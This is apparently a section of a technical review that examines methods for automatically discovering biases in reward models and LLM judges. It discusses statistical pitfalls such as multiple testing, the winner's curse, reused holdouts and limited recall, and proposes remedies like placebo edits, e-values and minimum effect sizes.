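*RewardExplainer* looked for biases in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B by examining where it disagreed with people. A trained explainer gave reasons for the model's preferences on 50 pairs of answers. The paper kept a reason only if the model had preferred the answer that humans liked less and the reason had passed both the adding and the removing test. GPT-5.5 then grouped the remaining reasons into six "mechanisms".

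The paper illustrates these biases with a question about what accuracy to expect from an updated model. The model previously reached 68% and is now expected to reach around 70%, give or take 2 points. The unedited answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

| Mechanism | What it does | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Says the same thing at greater length | Repeats the estimate in a second sentence |
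| Polished prestige style | Uses more formal or technical wording | "anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" |
| Contextual mirroring | Restates details that the user supplied | Begins with the earlier 68% |
| Scope broadening | Adds related matters beyond the request | Mentions precision and recall |
| Assertive decisiveness | Uses stronger or more definite wording | "can expect" becomes "should expect" |
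| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds precise ranges or caveats | Claims "80–90% confidence" in the estimate |

The last example is another invention, since nothing in the question supports a confidence of 80% to 90%.

Requiring disagreement with human preferences has the advantage over Wang and colleagues' method of not relying on an LLM judge, but it doesn't show that the named feature was at fault. If people reject an answer because of a factual error, and the reward model prefers it partly because it responds to the user's situation, this contextual mirroring would pass the filter even if it was the best thing about the answer. The paper doesn't report the strength of any of the six biases or how many of the 50 pairs support each one.

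In a separate analysis of 100 pairs, *RewardExplainer* summarised the same reward model's preferences in 15 statements, without trying to isolate faults. Some describe good qualities, such as breaking a process into ordered steps. Others seem to conflict. According to one, RM-Mistral-7B favours answers that avoid digression, but according to another, it favours answers that go beyond the question to give wider context. Each preference might hold on a different kind of prompt, but the analysis doesn't separate the prompts by topic.

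### How new are the findings?

Researchers already knew that reward models and LLM judges can favour length, formatting, flattery, a confident tone, appeals to authority and convincing falsehoods. The table compares these with the ten biases found in Skywork-V2-8B, the 14 in Qwen3 8B and the six in RM-Mistral-7B. "Narrow version" means a specific form of a preference that earlier work had described. Some placements are debatable.

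| | Skywork-V2-8B | Qwen3 8B | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates a known bias | – | Length; formatting | Verbosity padding |
| Narrow version of a known bias | Uncited quotation; clarifications in brackets; claim of continuous learning; praise for vigilance; encouragement to document observations | Accuracy; educational value; elaboration; information; explanation; actionable information; educational | Polished prestige style; contextual mirroring; scope broadening; assertive decisiveness |
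| Apparently new | Triple spaces; statement of objectivity; mental health suggestion; reporting checklist; mistakes that lead to discovery | Action; stereotype; moral licensing | Quantified uncertainty |
| Not a preference for a feature | – | Confirmation; numerical | – |

Of the 30 findings, three restate known biases, 16 are narrower versions of known biases, and nine look new. Of these nine, moral licensing and stereotype bias raised Qwen3 8B's error rate by only 0.4 and 0.8 points. Four of the five in Skywork-V2-8B add text to short answers, so their effect may come partly from the added length. Triple spaces are the clearest new finding, since they add no words and no earlier list of biases included anything like them.

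Earlier lists of biases may also have influenced the six mechanisms that *RewardExplainer* reports. The prompt that its explainer learned to answer gives examples of shortcuts a reward model might take, including unnecessary length, prestige language and confidence. Three of the six mechanisms closely match those examples.

Finding a narrow version of a known bias can still be useful. *RewardExplainer* argues that concrete descriptions are easier to act on than broad ones such as "length" or "confidence", because a rewriter can add that exact feature to an answer to produce training data. Made-up content has been a known problem for years, but a developer learns something more specific from the finding that one invented quotation from an official raises the score by more than a point.

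### Are the confirmed biases really faults?

Several items on Wang and colleagues' list sound like good practice. Explaining a technical term in brackets helps many readers, and a person in distress may well need to hear about professional help.

Wang and colleagues support their claim that these features are undesirable in three ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the answers without the features, and they expect that any sufficiently capable and well-aligned judge would do much the same. Before the final test, they also checked the candidates by hand and kept only those that people would find undesirable. They print randomly chosen pairs so that readers can check for themselves.

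The printed pairs mostly support them. One user asks whether the model has any subjective experience and requests a short answer. The edited reply says that it has no feelings or point of view "(no first-person awareness)" and lacks self-awareness "(subjective experience)". The brackets repeat the rest of the sentence and lengthen an answer that was meant to be short. Another user wants confirmation that the rapper Tupac Shakur faked his death, and the edited reply suggests seeing a mental health professional if the topic is distressing. Nothing in the question suggests distress, so the advice seems condescending.

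In both cases, the fault is in how the edited answers use the feature. A bracket that explained an unfamiliar word would improve an answer, but the description "brief parenthetical clarifications" covers useful and useless brackets alike. The judge's win rate of 0.34 for this feature means it preferred the version with brackets, or called a tie, in a substantial minority of pairs. The mental health suggestion might do much better on the topic of emotional support, where some users are distressed, but Wang and colleagues report its effect only on conspiracy theories. A developer who trained a reward model to penalise the suggestion everywhere could discourage good advice.

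For two other features, the judge's preference depended on which model rewrote the answers. When Claude Haiku 4.5 made the edits, the judge slightly preferred answers that encouraged the user to document observations (a win rate of 0.55) and answers that described the mistakes leading to discovery (0.57). With the other two rewriters, it preferred the answers without these features, which had win rates between 0.11 and 0.32. Haiku may have written better versions of these features, in which case its higher win rates partly reflect the quality of the writing.

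Human raters could settle many of these doubts by comparing a sample of the pairs without knowing which answer the rewriter had edited. Wang and colleagues used the LLM judge because human judgement is costly, and only the researchers checked its verdicts. Such a study is hardly necessary to show that favouring triple spaces is a bias, but it is necessary for clarifying brackets.

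## How many of the confirmed biases are false discoveries?

Human raters could settle whether a preference is a fault, but not whether the target model has it. Scores vary from prompt to prompt, so a feature that has no effect on a reward model's scores will sometimes appear to raise them on the prompts the pipeline happens to draw. If the feature then passes the tests, it is a *false discovery*. Side effects of the editing can also produce false discoveries, and more data does not remove those.

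### Testing 320 candidates at once

A significance test gives each candidate a *p-value*, the probability that a feature with no effect would produce a result at least this strong. Testing at the 5% level means accepting any candidate with a p-value below 0.05, so a candidate with no effect passes one time in 20. Wang and colleagues test 320 candidates per topic. If none of them had any effect, about 320 × 0.05 = 16 would still pass, and the probability that none passed would be 0.95³²⁰, or about one in 13 million. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025), a paper on systems in which language models generate and test scientific hypotheses, makes the same calculation for 2,000 hypotheses tested overnight and gets about 100 false positives.

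A feature counts as a bias in Wang and colleagues' sense if the reward model favours it and the judge does not. If these two conditions were tested independently at the 5% level, a feature with no effect on either model would pass both tests only once in 400 times. But the pipeline steers its proposer toward features that people dislike, and the judge does reject many of them. For those features, only the reward test can screen out chance results.

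Statisticians have two common ways of allowing for many tests. One is to limit the *family-wise error rate*, the probability that at least one harmless candidate passes. The *Bonferroni correction* does this by multiplying every p-value by the number of tests. With 320 candidates, a p-value has to be below 0.05 ÷ 320 ≈ 0.00016 to pass. The correction is valid no matter how the tests depend on each other, but it rejects many real but weak effects.

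The other is to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of harmless candidates among those that pass. The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k · q / m

and accepts the first k candidates, where q is the false discovery rate that the researcher will tolerate. If 40 of 320 candidates pass at q = 0.05, the weakest of them may have a p-value as high as 0.00625, which is 40 times the Bonferroni limit. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependent ones. A developer who plans to read every finding by hand can probably live with one false entry in 20. A researcher who wants to publish a single surprising bias can't.

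### Why the best candidate looks too good

Selecting the candidate with the highest measured R(A) also tends to overstate the size of its effect, because its score probably reflects both a strong preference and prompts that happened to favor it. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

A single round of testing in this search could make a feature with no effect look as strong as triple spaces, which averaged 1.16 points in the final test. The 95% confidence interval for triple spaces under GPT-5-mini extended 0.30 points either side of the average, on about 250 pairs. That implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points between pairs, and a standard error of about 0.43 on a search batch of 32 prompts. If none of 320 candidates had any effect, the best would still score, on average, about 2.9 standard errors above zero, or 1.25 points.

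Noise of this size can also make a bias look weaker than it is. Triple spaces scored 0.41 on their search batch, less than half of their later average, and a search that kept only the highest values of R(A) might have dropped them.

### From 17 candidates to ten

Fresh data solves both problems. Wang and colleagues validate the short list on held-out prompts, where a harmless candidate that got through the search by luck has the same 5% chance of passing as one chosen at random. The correction therefore has to cover only the tests run on the new data. At the 5% level, ten candidates from one topic would each need a p-value below 0.005, whereas all 320 would each need one below 0.00016.

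Up to 200 candidates reached validation, and 17 passed. The final test, on a separate set of prompts, removed seven of those 17. The table gives their corrected p-values, which had to be below 0.01 on both tests for a candidate to pass.

| Feature | Reward test | Judge test | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a "Notes" section to code documentation | 0.074 | 0.094 | both |
| Claims to have run a search and reports findings | 0.021 | 1.0 | both |
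| Vocabulary from cognitive psychology | 0.57 | below 0.001 | reward |
| Long, multi-sentence bullets | 0.088 | below 0.001 | reward |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | below 0.001 | 1.0 | judge |
| Includes a "What would change my view" sentence | below 0.001 | 0.50 | judge |
| Offers a silent version of each video idea | below 0.001 | 1.0 | judge |

A feature that fails the test may still be harmful. The "What would change my view" sentence raised Skywork-V2-8B's reward by 1.7 to 3.1 points with every rewriter, but the judge's preference varied. It preferred the answer without the sentence when GPT-5-mini or Grok did the rewriting, and the answer with it when Haiku did.

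The p-values in the table come from a *partial conjunction test*. It checks that a bias appears with at least two of the three rewriters. Wang and colleagues sort the three p-values so that p₁ < p₂ < p₃ and use

p = 2 · p₂

Doubling the middle p-value is enough, even if the rewriters' results are not independent. Suppose the bias is real for at most one rewriter, so at least two of the three p-values come from tests with no effect. The middle value falls below a limit t only if at least two of the three values do, and at least one of those must come from a test with no effect. If exactly two tests have no effect, each of their p-values falls below t with probability t, so the probability that either does is at most 2t. If all three tests have no effect, the probability that at least two of their p-values fall below t is at most 1.5t.

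For the long bullets, GPT-5-mini's edits produced by far the largest effect and a tiny p-value, but the test uses Grok's p-value instead, which is about 0.0026. Doubling it gives 0.0052, and multiplying by 17 candidates gives 0.088, so the largest effect in the study fails the test.

According to the appendix text, that last multiplication, the Bonferroni correction, applies within each topic, but according to the table's caption it applies globally, with a factor of 17. The caption appears to be right, because recomputing the reward p-values from the published averages and intervals gives results close to the printed ones only with the factor of 17. The list is the same either way. With a correction within topics, the "Notes" section and the claimed search would pass the reward test but still fail the judge test, the "Notes" section with a p-value of about 0.011. The long bullets would still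 exceed the 0.01 limit on reward, by less than 0.001.

The type of correction matters more. Applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 1% to the same p-values, separately for the reward and judge tests, would confirm 12 candidates instead of 10. The two additions would be the "Notes" section and the long bullets. The rewriters disagreed more on the long bullets than on any other feature.

The earlier validation step is weaker than the final test. It pools the results of the three rewriters in a one-sided t-test, so a candidate can pass because of a very large effect from just one rewriter. The long bullets average 2.54 points over the three rewriters, the claimed search 1.18 and the psychology vocabulary 0.96, and in each case most of the total comes from GPT-5-mini. All three candidates later failed the reward test.

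Pooling raises a second difficulty, because three rewrites of one answer are not three independent observations. If n answers each have three rewrites, and the reward differences correlate at ρ, the standard error of the pooled average is

SE = ( σ / √(3n) ) · √(1 + 2ρ)

where σ is the standard deviation of a single difference. A test that treats the rewrites as independent leaves out the second factor. At 0.5, roughly the correlation between Wang and colleagues' rewriters, the factor is √2, so the true standard error would be about 1.4 times the stated one. A nominal 1% test would then let harmless candidates through about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues do not say whether their t-tests allow for this. Any error of this kind would have admitted too many candidates to the final 17, but it can't have affected the ten, because the partial conjunction test does not pool.

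With a 1% limit on each set of tests, the probability that even one of the ten biases is on the list by chance is therefore at most about 2%. Six of the ten would still have passed if Wang and colleagues had corrected for all 6,400 candidates that the search budget allows across 20 topics. The four that would have failed are the statement of objectivity, the praise for vigilance, the reporting checklist and the mistakes that lead to discovery.

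### An acceptance rule with no margin

*BiasScope* uses a much looser rule. It confirms a candidate bias if the judge's error rate on JudgeBench rises at all, with no significance test and no correction for the number of candidates.

Suppose a feature has no effect, but rewriting the answers changes the judge's verdict on 60 of the 620 pairs. Each change is equally likely to introduce an error or correct one. The two kinds balance exactly about 10% of the time. Otherwise the error rate is as likely to rise as to fall, so the feature passes the rule about 45% of the time. Of 40 harmless candidates, about 18 would enter the library.

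Under the same assumption, the difference between the two kinds of change has a standard deviation of √60 ≈ 7.7 verdicts, or 7.7 ÷ 620 ≈ 1.25 percentage points. For 40 candidates tested at the 5% level, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05 ÷ 40 = 0.00125, which corresponds to about 3 standard errors. A candidate would need to raise the error rate by about 3.8 points to pass the test. If rewriting changed 150 verdicts instead of 60, the required rise would be about 6 points.

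In the published results for the Qwen3 8B judge, seven of the 14 accepted biases raised the error rate by more than 6 points and would pass regardless of how many verdicts changed. Five raised it by between 3.8 and 5.6 points, and whether they pass depends on how many verdicts changed, which can't be determined from the error rates. The last two, stereotype bias and moral licensing, raised it by less than a point and would fail regardless.

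Moral licensing passed with an error rate of 37.1%, compared with 36.7% on the unaltered pairs, a difference of two or three pairs. The error rate on the unaltered pairs varied by about as much between rounds, from 36.7% in the first to 36.6% in the second and 37.1% in the third and fourth. This happened even though *BiasScope* used fixed random seeds and settings meant to make the judge's output repeatable. If the loop had tested moral licensing against the third round's baseline, the rates would have been equal and it would have failed.

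The rule may also favour acceptance for a reason unrelated to sampling. When a judge is right more often than wrong, randomly disturbing its verdicts spoils more of them than it corrects, which pushes its error rate up toward 50%. If rewriting turned one verdict in five into a coin toss, a judge's error rate would rise from 36.7% to 39.4% even if the judge preferred no particular feature. *BiasScope* reports that the inserted biases raised error rates most on maths questions, where the seven judges began with the fewest errors. The average increase there was 11.1 points. *BiasScope* concludes that simple domains are more vulnerable to bias, but disturbance could explain part of the pattern, because the same amount of it raises a low error rate more than a high one.

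As a group, however, the findings have good support. Disturbance can't push errors past 50%, so the rise in the Llama judge's error rate on coding questions from 52.4% to 61.5% suggests that it preferred many of the altered answers. The average rise per judge was between 4.5 and 10.8 points. A library made up entirely of lucky candidates would show a rise of only about 1 point if 60 verdicts changed, and about 2.3 points if half of all verdicts did. Chance alone therefore can't have produced these libraries.

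Chance could still have produced some of the confirmed biases. Among the 48 confirmed for the smallest Qwen judge, 24 false ones with measured effects averaging 2 points and 24 real ones averaging 7 would give the reported average of 4.5. The published averages can't rule this out, partly because they come from the same 620 pairs used to decide which candidates to accept. This reuse inflates the measured effects, a problem known as the winner's curse. The inflation is negligible for strong biases, since a feature with a true effect of 8 points would pass on almost any sample, but it may account for the whole measured effect of weak ones.

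The tables in *BiasScope* list only accepted biases. A count of rejected candidates would narrow the range without further experiments. If harmless candidates pass 45% of the time, about 45 are accepted for every 55 rejected. A search that accepted 29 candidates and rejected 10 would therefore have accepted at most about eight harmless ones. If it had rejected 30 instead, only a handful of the 29 might be real biases.

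RewardExplainer's paired edits can also produce false discoveries. If any rise in reward passes the adding test and any fall passes the removing test, an edit with no real effect would pass each test about half the time and both about 25% of the time. If every real reason passes both, the 48.44% pass rate for the Llama-based reward model would mean that about 69% of the proposed reasons were not real, and that these made up about a third of those that passed. This is a rough guess, but it shows why a pass rate needs to be compared with that of arbitrary edits.

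### One test set, used many times

Corrections such as Bonferroni assume that the researcher chooses the hypotheses without looking at the test data. An adaptive search breaks that assumption, because each round's candidates depend on how earlier ones performed. Suppose a candidate that isn't a real bias passes because it happens to suit a few dozen test prompts. The search then writes variations of it. If it tests them on the same prompts, the rewriter makes similar edits to the same answers, so the variations tend to pass for the same reason. The library would end up with several entries that seem to support each other but all come from one chance result. Correcting for the number of candidates in the final round would not help, since the search has already tailored them to the data.

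Wang and colleagues avoid most of this by drawing a new random batch of prompts each round and keeping the validation prompts separate. *BiasScope* reuses all of JudgeBench in every round. Its loop is still less prone to the problem than one that refines its best candidates, because JudgeBench affects the next round only through one yes-or-no answer per candidate. The loop also looks for new mistakes on a different dataset. A pipeline that also showed the proposer the size of each rise, or the prompts that produced it, would leak much more information about the validation data.

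*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a *reusable holdout*, a way to reuse a test set safely. The analyst can do anything with the training data but can reach the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each question, Thresholdout compares the training average with the held-out average. If they are close, it returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out average with random noise added. The guarantee holds because a short record could describe everything the analyst has learned from the held-out data, which leaves little room to tailor later questions to that data.

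A bias search could use Thresholdout directly. The pipeline would compute R(A) on a search set, Thresholdout would check it against a held-out set, and the proposer would receive a corrected figure only when the two sets disagreed. However, according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses a reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of its size. That is probably enough for several hundred pairs and a few hundred candidates, although constant factors matter at that scale. *The Generic Holdout* proposes a different mechanism that covers a wider range of hypotheses, and suggests generating hypotheses on one dataset by any method, then confirming them on the holdout before publication.

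None of this helps if the code fails to keep the validation data separate. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* points out that a language model writing analysis code may accidentally train on the validation data, which would make the p-values too low in a way that no correction could fix. In a bias search, the equivalent mistake would be to let the proposer read validation prompts.

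### Evidence that accumulates over rounds

P-values are awkward for a search that tests its surviving candidates repeatedly. A researcher who checks after every batch and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will accept far more than 5% of the candidates that have no effect. *E-values* allow this kind of checking. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 when the feature has no effect, like the payout on a one-dollar bet at fair odds. In that case, the probability that it reaches 1/α is at most α, so the threshold for the 5% level is 20.

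E-values from successive batches multiply together, and the product is still an e-value. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER on this property. One language model agent proposes an experiment that could refute a scientific hypothesis, and another runs it and returns a p-value. POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value with

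e = κ · p^(κ−1)

where κ lies between 0 and 1. With κ = ½ this is 1 ÷ (2√p). In their example, about whether a particular gene regulates an immune signal, the first experiment gave p = 1.0 and so an e-value of 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088, an e-value of 5.3, and a running product of 2.67. The third produced no result, which seems to have counted as another 0.5. The fourth gave p = 0.00047 and an e-value of 23, which took the product to 30.78.

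A bias search could apply the same idea to single test pairs. Each candidate would have a running value that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 whenever the reward model scores the version with the feature higher, and by 0.5 whenever it scores it lower. If the reward model has no bias either way, both outcomes are equally likely and the average factor is 1. After 32 evenly split pairs, a candidate's value would be about 0.01, and the pipeline could drop it early. If the version with the feature scored higher in four pairs out of five, the value would reach 20 after about 16 pairs. The test would remain valid no matter when the pipeline stopped.

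The *e-BH procedure* is the e-value version of Benjamini-Hochberg, for testing many candidates. It sorts the m e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m ÷ (qk), and accepts the first k candidates. With 40 candidates and q = 0.05, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 800, while ten discoveries need at least 80 each. The procedure is valid however the e-values depend on each other, so it suits candidates that share prompts and original answers. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) builds on this work for automated searches for a model's behaviours. It limits the share of false findings across a whole list, whereas Huang and colleagues limit the error on one hypothesis tested by many experiments.

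These guarantees have two conditions that a bias search could easily break. First, each batch must be data that didn't influence the choice of candidate, so a pipeline that draws the same prompts twice can't count them twice. Second, Huang and colleagues require that whenever the main hypothesis is false, every experiment's null hypothesis is true, and they use a language model to check that each experiment is relevant. For test pairs, this means a reward model that doesn't respond to the feature must give both versions the same average score. The condition fails whenever the rewriter changes something else that raises the score, and the e-values then grow as quickly as they would for a real bias.

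### Placebo edits and a minimum effect

More prompts make this last problem worse. The significance tests check whether the average difference is above zero, and 250 pairs can be enough to make even a small side effect significant. For example, triple spaces had a standard error of about 0.15 in the final test. With that standard error, a half-point bonus for text that a strong model has tidied would be more than three standard errors above zero. If all three rewriters tidy the text, the partial conjunction test would confirm the side effect with high statistical confidence.

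Even a strict statistical filter provides little evidence about causes. Ravuru and Srivastava combine the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a second test on held-out data, a stricter filter than any in *BiasScope*. Yet BERT relied on none of the 13 film-review patterns that passed.

A *placebo edit* would measure the side effects directly. The rewriter gets the same instructions but for a feature that should not matter, such as replacing one neutral word with a synonym, and the pipeline treats the result like any other candidate. A reward model search would then compare each candidate's average rise with the average rise from placebos instead of with zero. In *BiasScope*, the share of 40 placebos that pass would replace the assumed 45%, and it would include both sampling noise and the general disturbance that pushes error rates toward 50%. Rewriting and scoring a placebo takes as much compute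 as a real candidate, so running 40 would add a noticeable amount, but only once for each target model and rewriter.

Setting a *minimum effect size* takes less work, since it needs no new edits. The researcher decides in advance how strong a bias must be to matter, then tests whether the bias exceeds that figure instead of zero. Ravuru and Srivastava do this with a minimum odds ratio. For a reward model, a minimum of half a point would be reasonable, because a bias of that size raises an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even comparison only from 50% to 62%.

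Based on the published averages and intervals, five of Wang and colleagues' ten biases would pass the partial conjunction test with a half-point limit: clarifications in brackets, the statement of objectivity, triple spaces, the mental health suggestion and encouragement to document observations. The uncited quotation would narrowly fail, with a corrected p-value of about 0.05, although the broader preference for invented details, at 2.52 points, is well above the limit. The claim of continuous learning, the praise for vigilance, the reporting checklist and the mistakes that lead to discovery would also fail. The measured effects of the biases that fail are real differences between the edited and original answers, but a modest side effect of the edits could explain enough of each difference that the feature itself is not shown to be the cause.

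## How far do the results depend on what the proposer already expects?

A search can make false discoveries, listing features that are not real biases, and it can also miss real ones. Significance tests can't catch these misses, because the pipeline only tests features that the proposer suggests. *Recall* is the share of a target model's real biases that a pipeline finds. Nobody can calculate it for an ordinary reward model, because that would require a complete list of the model's biases.

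The search probably finds some biases more reliably than others. The proposer learned from text that includes many discussions of length, flattery and emojis, so it will tend to suggest those features more readily than ones nobody has written about. Wang and colleagues' instructions also discourage features that would take major edits to add or remove, because such edits would spoil the test pairs. Their search was therefore very unlikely to report a preference for length, the best documented bias.

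### Planting a bias to see whether the proposer names it

Wang and colleagues tested recall by planting biases in an ordinary reward model. They chose three features that a simple text-matching pattern can detect: an opening filler such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and bulleted or numbered lists. The same reward model played both the target and the judge. For an answer with the planted feature, the scores were

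target: r + b + noise

judge: r − b + noise

where r is the model's normal score, b is the planted bonus, and the noise is a random number centred on zero that stands for every other influence on the score. Answers without the feature got the noise but not the bonus. The experiment covered only the step in which the proposer reads scored answers and writes the first candidates, and a trial counted as a success if the planted feature was among them. Each point on the resulting graphs rests on ten trials.

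The first test used only the affirmative openings, with a fixed bonus and varying noise. The proposer still suggested the right feature when the bonus was very small compared with the noise. This is surprising because the scores then contain almost no information about the feature. If the noise has a standard deviation ten times the bonus, an answer with the feature outscores an equally good answer without it only about 53% of the time. This rises to just 76% when the standard deviation equals the bonus.

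Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the proposer probably suggests features that could plausibly cause a difference in score, more or less regardless of the actual scores. This helps with familiar features, because the right guess gets onto the list even when the data are noisy, and later tests can remove the wrong guesses. But it also means that the first round gets little guidance from the target model and resembles a checklist the proposer writes after looking over a few answers.

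The second test varied how often the sampled answers had the feature, by pairing the three features with different topics. The proposer succeeded most often when a good share of the answers had the feature and a good share lacked it, and it did worse at both extremes. The curve is very rough because each point has only ten trials. Five successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate between 24% and 76%, and eight out of ten with a rate between 49% and 94%.

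The shape is still believable, because simple counting predicts it. Suppose the proposer reads six answers to a prompt, and a share p of all answers has the feature. The probability that the six include both kinds is

1 − p⁶ − (1 − p)⁶

which is 97% when half of all answers have the feature, 26% when 5% or 95% do, and 6% when 1% or 99% do. Without both kinds in view, the proposer has no contrast to describe. So the answers matter a good deal, even if their scores don't.

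The variation step makes up for some of the difficulty with rare features, as it did with triple spaces. Nothing similar helps with very common features, and no confirmed bias involved a feature present in more than about a third of the original answers. If nearly every answer has a feature, the proposer has no contrast to work from, and the rewriter, which only adds features, has almost nothing to add. The method would miss a reward model's preference for something that all six sampled models habitually do, unless the proposer happened to describe it as a bias against answers that lack it.

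A more basic limit of the experiment is that all three planted features are well known. Wang and colleagues had already measured lists and affirmative openings among other formatting features, and a proposer could suggest any of the three from memory. They conclude that their pipeline "likely hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive biases", which is fair if the claim is limited to obvious biases. A harder test would plant something without a common name, such as a bonus for answers whose second sentence is shorter than the first. This would take little compute, since the reward model is the judge.

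### What one typo led to

The search reached triple spaces through a typo in one sampled answer on the politics topic. If one noticeable mistake per sample is the average rate for the six models on such prompts, a new sample of the same size would contain none about 37% of the time. Even if it did contain a typo, the proposer would have to mention it, and the search would then have to move from typos to spacing.

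The later measurements of triple spaces across all 20 topics make it possible to estimate recall for this one bias. Triple spaces clearly raised Skywork-V2-8B's score on eleven topics, and the final list has them on one. Five of the other ten topics produced no final candidates at all, even though triple spaces raise the score there too:

| Topic with no final candidates | R(A) for triple spaces |
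|---|---|
| Odd but harmless requests | +1.43 ± 0.31 |
| Ethical dilemmas | +1.30 ± 0.37 |
| Medical advice | +1.09 ± 0.31 |
| Creative writing | +0.82 ± 0.29 |
| Subtle misconceptions | +0.41 ± 0.31 |

The first four effects are large enough that the search would very probably have confirmed them if it had proposed triple spaces, assuming the judge dislikes triple spaces on those topics as much as it does on politics. The removal of near-duplicates by hand would explain these gaps only if the search had found triple spaces on each topic and nothing else worth keeping. More likely, the proposer never suggested them. The pipeline missed this bias almost everywhere, though it affects more than half the topics.

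### Does a search stop because the biases run out?

*BiasScope* offers more evidence about the proposer, because it ran the same search with different ones and counted the results over several rounds. Its starting library of seven biases has these members:

- length
- the position of an answer or of information within it
- appeals to authority
- the mention of a well-known model's name
- correct conclusions that hide faulty reasoning
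- a positive or negative tone
- labels saying that a text has been revised or improved

The proposer then has to decide whether a "cognitive bias" caused each of the judge's mistakes. Its prompt includes a sample output that names length bias, with an instruction to copy the sample's format and ignore its content.

This wording seems to have influenced the names. The published lists include terms from human psychology, such as confirmation bias, hindsight bias, moral licensing and overconfidence. Several of the names fit poorly. When a Mistral judge assumed that a pufferfish lacked the qualities needed for public office, the proposer called this "speciesism". A prompt that asked what the wrongly chosen answers had in common might have produced fewer psychological terms and more features that a rewriter could add.

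In one experiment, *BiasScope* replaced the seven biases in the starting library with five social ones, concerning gender, race, pronouns, culture and names, and ran one round on three judges. Most of the biases it found were still cognitive. The paper suggests that social biases have little effect on these judges. That may be true, but the proposer's instructions to look for cognitive biases could also explain the result.

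The result does show that the starting library does not dictate what the search finds. It is also an accidental test of recall, because the seven usual biases were no longer in the library and the search could rediscover them. The search found length bias in all three judges, with help from the sample output, and authority bias in one, but it did not find the others. *BiasScope* shuffles the order of answers, which would hide a preference for position. Few answers in an ordinary dataset mention a model's name or say that an expert has revised them, so the proposer had little chance to notice biases toward either. This again suggests that what a search finds depends on what its answers contain.

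The three lists also overlap heavily. Nine of the twelve biases named for the Qwen judge appear by name in the Mistral judge's list of 21, and five appear in all three lists. The judges may well share those biases, but a single proposer working from the same questions would produce similar lists even if the judges differed. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

#### Changing the proposer

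*BiasScope* tested different proposers on two judges. The main runs used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, and the comparison used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. The table shows how many biases each search accepted.

| Judge | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 19 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27 | 19 | 17 |

The paper argues that the findings reflect the judges themselves, because a weak proposer would be expected to add spurious biases and the weaker one found fewer biases. This is reasonable evidence against the worry that poor proposers fill the library with spurious biases, but it doesn't address recall. The number of biases found in the same Llama judge ranges from 9 to 29 depending on the proposer, so at least two of the three searches missed many biases or at least one accepted many that were not real.

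Capability doesn't fully explain the order either, because Qwen2.5-72B found the most biases and is older than both GPT-OSS models. The proposer also merges similar biases in this loop, so a model that merges more readily would report fewer biases without having missed any.

The comparison lacks the most useful figure, which is how many biases two proposers found in common. Ecologists use a similar overlap to estimate the size of an animal population. If one search finds n₁ biases, another finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

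N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m

For the Llama judge, lists of 29 and 19 biases with 15 in common would suggest about 37 biases in total, while only 5 in common would suggest about 110. The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that all biases are equally easy to find. Two language models that favour the same familiar features would violate both assumptions and make the overlap too large, so the estimate would be a minimum. False discoveries would raise the estimate, because each proposer would add different ones to its list.

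#### Four rounds

The number of new biases falls from round to round. For Qwen3 8B, the one judge with a published breakdown, the four rounds added 9, 4, 1 and 0.

These figures fit *BiasScope*'s view that the biases were running out, but the same figures would appear if the proposer had no new biases to suggest. Every round uses the same proposer, judge and questions, and only the inserted biases change. The merging step adds to the effect. Its prompt tells the proposer to reject a new bias that is highly similar to one in the library, and the prompt counts belonging to the same category as a ground for similarity. Once the library contains "information bias" and "elaboration bias", the proposer could easily reject a preference for invented quotations as too similar.

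The gains from more data also suggest that there were more biases to find. For the Mistral judge, the last quarter of the data raised the count from 20 to 27. For the Llama judge, the same step added only one bias, so some searches may have been close to a limit, at least for that proposer. Swapping the proposer after the count flattens would test this directly. If the new one quickly adds confirmed biases that are not rewordings of the old ones, the judge had more biases than the first proposer could find.

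### A bias that the judge shares

In Wang and colleagues' pipeline, the reference judge, a second language model with its own expectations, also removes any bias that it shares with the reward model. Even a perfect proposer can't recover those biases. If a proposer named 60% of a reward model's biases and the judge kept 70% of those, recall would be at most 42%.

Several recent studies have measured how often language models make the same mistakes as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual formula for the number of independent votes in a correlated panel is

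n / ( 1 + (n − 1)ρ )

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. With ten judges and ρ = 0.21 it gives about 3.5, the figure they report. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a lower figure for nine leading models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. The nine models together were worth about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 by the same formula. The best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel, and the result also held when the judges compared pairs of answers on RewardBench.

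Using models with different designs doesn't remove the problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one judge of a different, cheaper type. The paper lists several possible causes, including similar training and the judges' tendency to read instructions too literally, but its data aren't enough to separate them.

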